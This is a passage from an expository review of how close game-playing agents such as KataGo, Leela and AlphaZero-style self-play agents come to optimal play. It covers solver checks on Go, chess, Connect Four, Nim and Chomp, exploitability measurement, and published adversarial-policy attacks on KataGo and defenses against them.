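| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo also played matches against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions. It kept White's win in 109 of them, or 90.8%, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. Husna's thesis reports a search of 100 visits per move, but the later paper reports 500. The match result is consistent with a 98.3% success rate on single moves, since at that rate six moves in a row would all be correct about 90% of the time. But the starting positions came from only nine games, so one difficult position late in a game could have caused several of the 11 losses.

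More search did not reliably improve accuracy. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily to about 60% on the original and modified problems, while the strong network's accuracy rose and then fell. This decline is weak evidence of a general trend. Each problem in a set of 22 counts for 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs.

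Individual problems provide better evidence that search can fail. In one problem, only one move wins, and KataGo did not find it even with more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at under 40% after every move it considered, even though White can force a win. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one with more search. Its evaluations in that problem barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones, so they gave further search little guidance.

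### What these errors say about the gap

The Go problems differ greatly from typical games because their designers composed them so that many small fights have nearly equal values and the result depends on half a point. According to KataGo's documentation, as reproduced in Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo 15994*, data from outside KataGo's own games helps it analyze kinds of situations that do not occur in those games. The 26% failure rate on the original problems therefore shows that KataGo's play is imperfect, but does not measure how often it makes mistakes in ordinary games.

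The chess results have a similar limitation, because the researchers weighted every position equally, while the suboptimality gap counts only positions that the program reaches. Many four-piece positions would hardly ever arise in a game between good players. Errors in these positions matter more if an opponent can steer the game toward them, as trained adversaries have done against KataGo with other kinds of positions.

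The results also depend on what counts as a mistake. Husna and Müller checked whether KataGo's moves preserved the win and whether they were the best available by the solver's measure of improvement. In the simplified problems where one move was best by this measure, KataGo with 100 visits preserved the win every time but chose the best move only 73.8% of the time. An agent rewarded only for winning loses no reward by choosing another winning move, so these choices don't add to its suboptimality gap. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in newer Go solvers, which tended to save a group of stones directly instead of gaining as much territory as possible.

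In chess, ignoring the speed of a win can also hide a failure. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program could therefore make only moves that the tablebase lists as winning, never get closer to checkmate, and end up drawing. Haque, Wei and Müller left the question of how often this happens to Leela for future work.

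## Learning Connect Four, Nim and Chomp from self-play

Researchers can check chess and Go programs exactly only near the end of a game, but they can check play in some smaller games from the first move. A game is weakly solved if researchers know a strategy that secures the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and strongly solved if they know a best move for every position that legal play can reach. Agents trained by self-play have come very close to perfect play in the solved game Connect Four. They have done much worse in the mathematical games Nim and Chomp, although the training runs were also smaller.

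### Separate pieces and shared moves

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the middle column. Each player has discs of one color, so a row of three with an open end usually favors the player whose discs they are. A network can learn many such patterns and judge most positions fairly well without working out the exact result.

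Nim and Chomp have no such patterns, because neither player owns any pieces and both have the same moves available. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

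The player to move is losing exactly when the position's Grundy number is zero. This number is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. For example, a player facing a single Nim heap of three counters can leave 0, 1 or 2 counters. Those heaps have Grundy numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the heap of three has Grundy number 3. A quick formula gives the Grundy number for any set of Nim heaps, but nobody has found a comparable formula for Chomp, so a solver has to work backward through the positions.

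### The rule for Nim

Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters. The formula writes these numbers in binary and adds each column without carrying, so an even number of ones gives 0 and an odd number gives 1:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total, called the nim-sum, is 010 in binary, or 2. If the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here the only move that does this is taking two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5.

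The method works because a move changes exactly one heap and therefore at least one column. Any move from a nim-sum of zero makes it nonzero, and the other player can then always return it to zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps returning it to zero takes the last counter.

Heaps of 1, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 0, so the player to move loses. Adding or removing a single counter makes the position a win. For example, heaps of 2, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 3, and heaps of 1, 4 and 4 have a nim-sum of 1. A network that evaluates a position by its resemblance to others will tend to rate all three alike and so misjudge some of them.

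Partial knowledge doesn't help much either. If every heap holds one counter or none, the result depends only on whether the number of counters is odd. Someone who sees all the heaps but one can only guess the result, whereas a chess player who can't see one corner of the board usually still has a good idea of who is ahead. A network that has learned to account for most of the heaps may therefore get no reward for its progress.

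A network can still represent the rule, so on small boards the difficulty is in learning it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. It never loses from any of the 448 winning positions with three heaps of up to seven counters.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game adds another of 13. They distinguish two levels of mastery, which correspond to the two kinds of solution. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds a best move in every legal position.

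Their example is a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. To be a champion, the first player only has to learn to remove the heap of two. After that, every heap holds one counter, so no later choice matters. An expert would also have to know what to do if, say, the heap of two and 57 heaps of one were left, which requires telling odd numbers from even ones.

The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose quickly during training with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, the rating stalled after about 420 rounds. Zhou and Riis also checked how often the value network correctly predicted whether the player to move was winning. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always predicting "winning", calculated from the number of positions with a nim-sum of zero.

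| Heaps | Possible positions | Trained value network | Always "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The 90% for five heaps is therefore no evidence that the network learned the rule. The move choices are more informative. With five heaps, the raw policy picked winning moves much more often than random choice, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than random.

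Individual positions show the difference between a champion and an expert. At the start of the five-heap game, the winning move is to take all nine counters from the largest heap, and the network gave this move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. Search did not correct the mistake, and the agent tried the winning move about nine times in more than four million search steps. In a six-heap position, search found the winning move after about 65,000 steps. At the start of the seven-heap game, the network rated all moves about equally, and four million search steps didn't help.

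Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to test whether the neural network was to blame. In the first, they replaced it with a table that stores a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table chose correctly about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds.

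The table is the stronger evidence, because the game and training procedure stayed the same. The game with separate heaps removes the odd-even problem, but it is also much easier in general, because one simple strategy is always right. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that other networks might do better. Theirs, for example, reads the heaps in order, although order doesn't matter in Nim.

### Showing the network earlier positions

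*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) proposed letting the network see recent positions as well as the current one. Suppose the agent has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, that heap goes from 101 to 010, so all three digits change. To bring the nim-sum back to zero, the agent has to change the same three digits in another heap, which it can do by reducing the 4 (100) to 3 (011). It can tell which digits to change by comparing the opponent's heap before and after the move, without computing the nim-sum of the whole board.

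Riis proved that a restricted class of networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone. Given earlier positions and a suitable search, such networks can in principle do so. The theorem concerns arbitrarily large boards, so it doesn't explain a failure on seven heaps. Comparing the current position with an earlier one also works only if the earlier one had a nim-sum of zero, so it helps an agent keep a win it already has but not find the first winning move.

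*NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London teaching page about this work, reports that a network given one position tended to stay near chance, while adding a second position made it possible to learn the local rule. The networks were trained on labeled examples, not through self-play. In a 2026 revision, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis describes the results as "representational possibilities, not guarantees of successful training".

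### Chomp and Connect Four under a solver

Kong and colleagues tested the proposal on Chomp in July 2026, as part of a comparison of three kinds of agent. The first was a standard AlphaZero-style agent. The second also took the two previous positions as input. For the third, a solver labeled the best moves in positions from the agent's own games, and training made those moves more probable. The researchers trained each kind with three random seeds, had it play 60 games against itself and compared its moves with the solver's. They also tested the agents on a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

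| Game | Agent | Games without error | Correct moves in games | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
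| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Earlier positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The standard Chomp agent played worse than its match rates suggest. Its first move was wrong in every game on both boards, so a perfect opponent would have won each time. As the first player, the agent therefore had the largest possible suboptimality gap, even though about half of its moves were correct. It played consistently well only when few squares remained.

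With the solver's help, the agent on the 10 by 11 board played like a champion, making no mistakes in 60 games from the start, but not like an expert, since it failed in six of 35 random positions. In Connect Four, the same help delayed the first error from about the second move to about the sixth on average, but the agent never played a flawless game.

The standard agent did play correctly in sample games on square Chomp boards, where the first player has a simple winning strategy. It took the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which left one row and one column of equal length, and then answered each move in one with the same move in the other. This strategy doesn't work on a 9 by 10 board, because the row and column would have different lengths.

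Adding earlier positions did not help, but this is only weak evidence against Riis's idea. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Chomp can remove a whole block of squares, so comparing two boards does not reveal a simple rule the way it does in Nim. An agent that gets the first move wrong also has no winning position to restore. Finally, Kong and colleagues kept the standard search, while Riis proposed a special one.

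Self-play alone may have done badly partly because the game results used to train the value network are sometimes misleading. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. Training on such a game teaches the network that a lost position is good.

### Which errors changed the result

Kong and colleagues counted a move as correct only if it had the solver's highest score. The Connect Four solver gives higher scores to quicker wins and slower losses, so some of the counted errors may not have changed the game's result.

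The paper prints one of the standard agent's games in full, and the solver marked eight of its 39 moves as errors. One of these delayed a win, and two hastened a loss from positions that were already lost. The other five, including the first move of the game, changed the result under perfect play. If only those five count as errors, the share of correct moves in this game rises from 79% to 87%.

The same correction can't be applied to all 60 games, because the proportion varies. In the printed game by the agent trained with the solver's moves, all three errors changed the result. So the 78.5% match rate is probably somewhat too low, but the agent's errors were real and began early. The Chomp figures don't have this problem, because every error the solver counted there gave away a won position.

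The short training is a more serious limitation. The Chomp agents learned from 7,000 games per run and the Connect Four agents from 14,000. Kong and colleagues tested only the final version of each agent and did not vary the amount of search. They also report no games against people or other programs, so their results show that the agents were imperfect but do not establish that they were superhuman.

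### Larger training runs

Much longer training nearly closed the gap in Connect Four. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents with networks of many sizes, using six random seeds for each size. Judging by their settings, each run used about 65 million positions, or roughly 2.6 million games, nearly 200 times as many as in the later study. The largest agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. A player 10 points behind has an expected score of 48.6%, compared with 50% for equally rated players.

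These networks were simple, with a few fully connected layers, and the agents used 300 search steps per move, compared with 800 in the later study by Kong and colleagues. The later agents' worse results therefore can't be due to less search or a simpler network. The amount of training can probably explain them, although other settings differed too.

Before the agents approached perfect play, their strength followed a power law. If agent A has a network with N_A parameters and agent B has one with N_B, the expected score of A is

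1 / (1 + (N_B / N_A)^0.88).

An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should thus score about 65%. The exponent was almost the same, 0.87, in Pentago, where players try to line up five marbles and rotate part of the board after each move. Training computation followed a similar law in both games, with an exponent of 0.55, if the network size suited the budget. An agent trained with ten times as much computation as its opponent should score about 78%.

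A near-equal score against the solver is evidence that an agent is a champion, but not that it is an expert, because the solver always plays for the fastest win or the slowest loss, and the games therefore cover only a small part of the possible positions. When Neumann and Gros tested the networks without search on positions from random play, the move probabilities were far from perfect at every network size, and the value estimates barely improved with size. However, the test counted only the fastest wins as correct, and search would have corrected some of the mistakes.

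### Rare positions

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked at how an agent's errors are distributed. They ranked positions by how often they came up in the agents' games. The frequency was roughly proportional to

1 / rank^α,

with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. An agent therefore sees a few openings constantly and most other positions very rarely.

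In Connect Four, the value network's error grew as positions became rarer, and larger networks had smaller errors. The rare positions were easier for a conventional solver because they tend to occur late in the game, when few moves remain. The network's accuracy thus depended more on how often it had seen a position than on how hard the position was. This fits the idea that Leela's mistakes in chess endings come from gaps in its training games. In Connect Four, some of these mistakes may have little effect on play, since search can easily reach the end of the game from a late position.

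In checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger still, so the fall did not mean that the agents had reached perfect play.

Games of Oware end with few seeds on the board, so the same simple endings recur often. The larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately but openings less accurately. The largest network first learned the openings and then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct evaluation of an opening changes as the agent improves, while the correct evaluation of an ending hardly changes, so a network that loses plasticity remembers the endings but forgets the openings. They have not confirmed this explanation, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

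## How much an opponent trained to exploit an agent can win

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent can win by taking advantage of an agent's mistakes, whereas a solver can count the mistakes themselves. An agent can be highly exploitable even if it beats all ordinary opponents, and the best-studied example is the Go program KataGo.

### Calculating exploitability

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who knows these percentages can compare three simple replies:

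| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and mixing it with other moves would lower the average. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and one who chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

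In many games, one side has an advantage, so the general formula covers both seats. If J(π₁, π₂) is the first player's expected return, then

exploitability = [max J(a, π₂) − min J(π₁, b)] / 2,

where the maximum is over all policies a for the first player and the minimum is over all policies b for the second. Suppose the first player should win 0.67 points per game under perfect play. An agent secures only 0.55 when it goes first, and gives up 0.83 to the best opponent when it goes second. Its exploitability is (0.83 − 0.55) / 2 = 0.14. This is also the average of its two shortfalls, 0.12 and 0.16, so exploitability is a suboptimality gap in the return that the agent can guarantee. The value of the game cancels out of the formula, which means that nobody has to solve the game first. But finding the best response still requires going through every position that could arise.

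If the exploitability is zero, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Equilibrium policies are safe, but they don't necessarily earn the most against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time only ties, on average, with someone who always plays rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, a nearly unexploitable policy won only 30% of what the best response would have won against a poorly trained A2C agent.

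### Exact measurements in games with hidden information

A good poker player has to be unpredictable, and ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this. DQN normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it can't learn to mix several actions in fixed proportions. PPO can, but in self-play its policy may cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both copies mostly play rock, training moves them toward paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Averaged over a full cycle, they may play each move about a third of the time, but the latest policy is always easy to beat.

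Researchers have developed methods to avoid such cycles. NFSP learns to beat the average of its own past policies. PSRO builds a collection of policies, each trained against the best mixture of the earlier ones. ESCHER estimates how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts toward the actions it should have taken more often. R-NaD penalizes the agent for moving away from a reference policy, which it updates periodically.

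Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether these methods beat simpler ones. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five fairly large games, usually in under two minutes. One is Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice they can only partly see. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of the connection game Hex on a three-by-three board, where players don't see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in two of these four games and loses the turn in the other two. The five games each have between 6 million and 27 million information states, the situations a player can tell apart from what it has seen and done.

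The researchers compared the four specialized methods with PPO and two related policy-gradient methods, PPG and MMD. At each update, MMD looks for the policy that maximizes

expected Q-value − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy).

With a uniform reference policy, the α term works much like an entropy bonus, and the last term limits the size of the update. PPO has counterparts to all three terms, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected it would do about as well.

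Each method was trained on each game with 50 combinations of settings and three seeds per combination. The best five combinations were then trained again with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO succeeded only occasionally, in one version of Hex.

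The differences were large. In these games, an exploitability of 1 means the best opponent wins every game from either seat. The table shows results for two of the games. The table-based solvers keep a separate entry for every information state. The MMD figures are approximate.

| Game | Best table-based solver | MMD | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.0004 | 0.14 | 0.79 or lower | 0.99 |
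| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.75 or lower | 1 |

An exploitability of 0.20 is equivalent to losing 60% of games and winning 40% against the best opponent. The solvers show that nearly perfect play is possible, so MMD's gap comes from learning with a network and limited experience. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million information states, so an agent can't visit them all in 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, every method's exploitability was still falling at the end of training.

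Poor settings may explain why PPO did badly in earlier comparisons. The best weights for the entropy bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. Those defaults may suit single-agent tasks, where a nearly deterministic policy is often fine. Timbers and colleagues trained their A2C agents with default settings, and the agents were slightly more exploitable than a player who chooses at random.

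The comparison still doesn't prove that specialized methods are unnecessary. Four of the five games are similar to one another, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of each specialized method, although dozens exist. The policy-gradient methods also had an advantage, because their default entropy weight came from earlier work on this kind of game, whereas the defaults for NFSP came from an example for Leduc poker. The search varied most settings by at most eightfold in either direction, so it may have missed better values for some methods.

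Later work has focused on reducing how much experience these methods need. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) adapts the idea behind Dreamer to games with hidden information. The program learns a model of the game and trains the agents partly on imagined games. During training, the model receives both players' actions, because otherwise it could not distinguish the game's rules from the opponent's habits. In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD with this model needed about a quarter as many real interactions to reach the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD.

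In Leduc poker, the same settings made R-NaD worse. The model never learned to represent properly how the private cards are dealt, and even a retuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card. Errors in the model's rules can therefore make an agent that trains in imagined games exploitable.

### Training an opponent for larger games

Timbers and colleagues proposed a way to train a best response in games like chess and Go, where nobody can compute one. Once an agent's policy is fixed, an opponent can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the policy that wins the most against it. Their method resembles AlphaZero, but the opponent's search predicts the agent's replies using the agent's own policy.

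The trained opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. In small games, where exact exploitability can be computed, the bound was fairly tight. The trained opponent achieved 97% of the exact value against an A2C agent in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker. Against a Texas hold'em player that always calls (matches every bet), it won only 69% of the maximum possible.

The method can also miss a weakness completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess and saved copies along the way. The opponent learned to beat an early copy but not later ones. The later copies were still far from perfect, since even the fully trained program could not beat Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the opponent never beat the later copies by chance and so had nothing to learn from. An agent can seem safe just because its attacker explores badly,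 which is the same problem that keeps Atari agents from finding rare rewards.

Holeček and Lisý used trained opponents for two larger games, Battleship and the card-bidding game Goofspiel. For each seat, they trained ten PPO opponents against the finished agent and kept the best result. The next table gives the resulting lower bounds on exploitability. These are half the values in their paper because Holeček and Lisý add the results for the two seats, whereas the table averages them.

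| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| MMD with NashDreamer | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| R-NaD | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| R-NaD with NashDreamer | 0.08 | 0.58 |

R-NaD did much better than MMD in Goofspiel, so the ranking that Rudolph and colleagues found does not hold in every game. NashDreamer halved R-NaD's bound in Goofspiel, but the two versions did about equally well in direct matches, so those matches alone would not have shown the improvement.

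### The circular-group attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used the same general approach against KataGo. Their adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it could not read the network's weights. Training worked as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
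2. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. It first faces an early, weaker version of KataGo. When it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then remove stones that have no chance of survival. The computer rules used in this test skip that step. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, so the territory didn't count. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go program.

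This weakness is arguably a technicality, and it was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result can still change, and the adversary then lost all of 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the protected version, which exposed a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one empty point touches it. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend it, and for most of the game estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%. That estimate often drops only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, and KataGo can't recover from losing so many stones.

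This adversary won every one of 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. More search helped KataGo only slowly. Here are the adversary's results against the standard version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. Their adversary won 97.3% of games at that setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that is about 0.95 points per game, close to the maximum. The adversary also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With so few games, the true win rate could easily be anywhere between about 58% and 84%, but the attack clearly still worked.

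Even amateurs beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A rating system such as Elo can't represent this cycle, because it gives each player a single number for strength.

People can also learn the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other players have used the method to beat several other Go programs.

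KataGo also makes errors in composed endgame problems, but those often involve a difference of half a point in positions that are hard for people too. Its errors with circular groups lose it a large part of the board in a situation a beginner can understand.

### Three attempts at a defense

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer began the first in December 2022 and has since started at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games from positions that contain circular groups or are about to form them. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary.

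The original adversary was fixed, however. When the researchers trained it further against a defended network, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This training took only 8% as much computation as the defense, and the new strategy was only slightly different from the old one. Search gave some protection. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a newly tuned adversary's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network was 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

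The same network was also vulnerable to what the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, and the researchers consider KataGo superhuman at 64. The attack becomes less effective with more search. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

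In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which makes KataGo build a larger, longer ring. This adversary won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. While KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. After each round, it beat nearly all the attacks it had faced, as long as it could search a little.

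The final version still lost to attacks it had not trained against. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers trained a separate adversary from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computation. With more search, at 4,096 visits, it won only 4%, and further training did not help.

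The third defense replaced the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs had used. Convolutional networks combine information from neighboring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. An adversary that they tuned against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with circular groups.

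The next table gives the main results. Its last column compares the computation used to train the adversary with that used to train the defender, where the researchers give a number.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Circular group | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Circular group | 65,536 | 27% | – |
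| May 2024 network | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The higher win rate against the May 2024 network came from a different adversary, so it doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker. All these figures are lower bounds, and they depend on how long and how well the researchers trained each adversary.

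The defenses made attacks harder. Once the adversary could beat the original KataGo at low visit counts, it quickly learned to win at high ones. This was much more difficult against the version that had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

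Circular groups rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, which fits the earlier evidence that game networks misjudge positions they have seldom seen. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because after nine rounds KataGo had played many games with circular groups and still lost when the shape or the stones inside the ring changed slightly. Human players find the new variants about as easy to defend against as the old ones. The network seems to have learned to recognize particular patterns without learning the general rule.

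Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual strategies. They suggest methods such as PSRO and R-NaD, which search for weaknesses more systematically. Rudolph and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that suggestion, since the original PSRO did badly even in tiny games, though those games, unlike Go, have hidden information.

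### Newer versions of KataGo

KataGo has improved since these tests. In May 2024, the project announced a larger and stronger series of networks on its training site, KataGo Distributed Training. In summer 2026, it released transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

We can't infer from these gains how the new networks would do against a trained adversary. The experiment with the vision transformer suggests that changing the network isn't enough by itself to defend against one. But that program had not trained on circular groups, while KataGo's main training has included them for years, so the new networks combined with that training may be harder to attack.

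A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how strong KataGo is against a person who plays normally. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. He started each game with two extra stones, an advantage that 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game.

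Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. In the deciding game, his lead shrank from 18.5 points to 11.5, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), so KataGo outplayed him but did not overcome the handicap. Even a perfect player could lose from such a start, so the result is not evidence of a large suboptimality gap.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo with sound play, but a less accomplished player using the circular-group attack had beaten an older version after giving it nine stones.

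### Whether any fixed player would lose

KataGo's defenders can object that the contest was unfair because the adversary practiced for a huge number of games against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. A human champion who could not remember past games would probably also lose to someone with unlimited practice against him.

In a game like Go, with no chance or hidden information, a deterministic player's exploitability can only be 0 or 1 if draws are impossible. One side can then force a win from the start. If the player always wins from that side, its exploitability is 0. If some sequence of moves leads it to throw away the win, the best opponent will play that sequence every time, and will also win when it has the winning side itself, so the exploitability is 1. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong player with one hidden weakness can be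 just as exploitable as a player who always resigns.

A win rate of 97% therefore shows little more than that KataGo is imperfect and that someone found a way to exploit it. The amount of computation the attack needed and the nature of the attack are more informative. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. By this standard, the original KataGo was fairly weak, since training the attack took a seventh as much computation as training KataGo, and later attacks on defended versions often took even less.

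The attack also doesn't depend on memorizing KataGo's exact replies. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but the adversary is so weak that it should have won almost no games. Human players, who can adapt the attack to each program, have used it much more successfully.

The strongest reply to the objection is that people can easily learn the defense. Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can have it explained to them and then know what to look for in every variation. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new variations. The researchers therefore used, as one test of robustness, whether an opponent could make a program commit a losing blunder that a human would not, and all of the defended programs failed.

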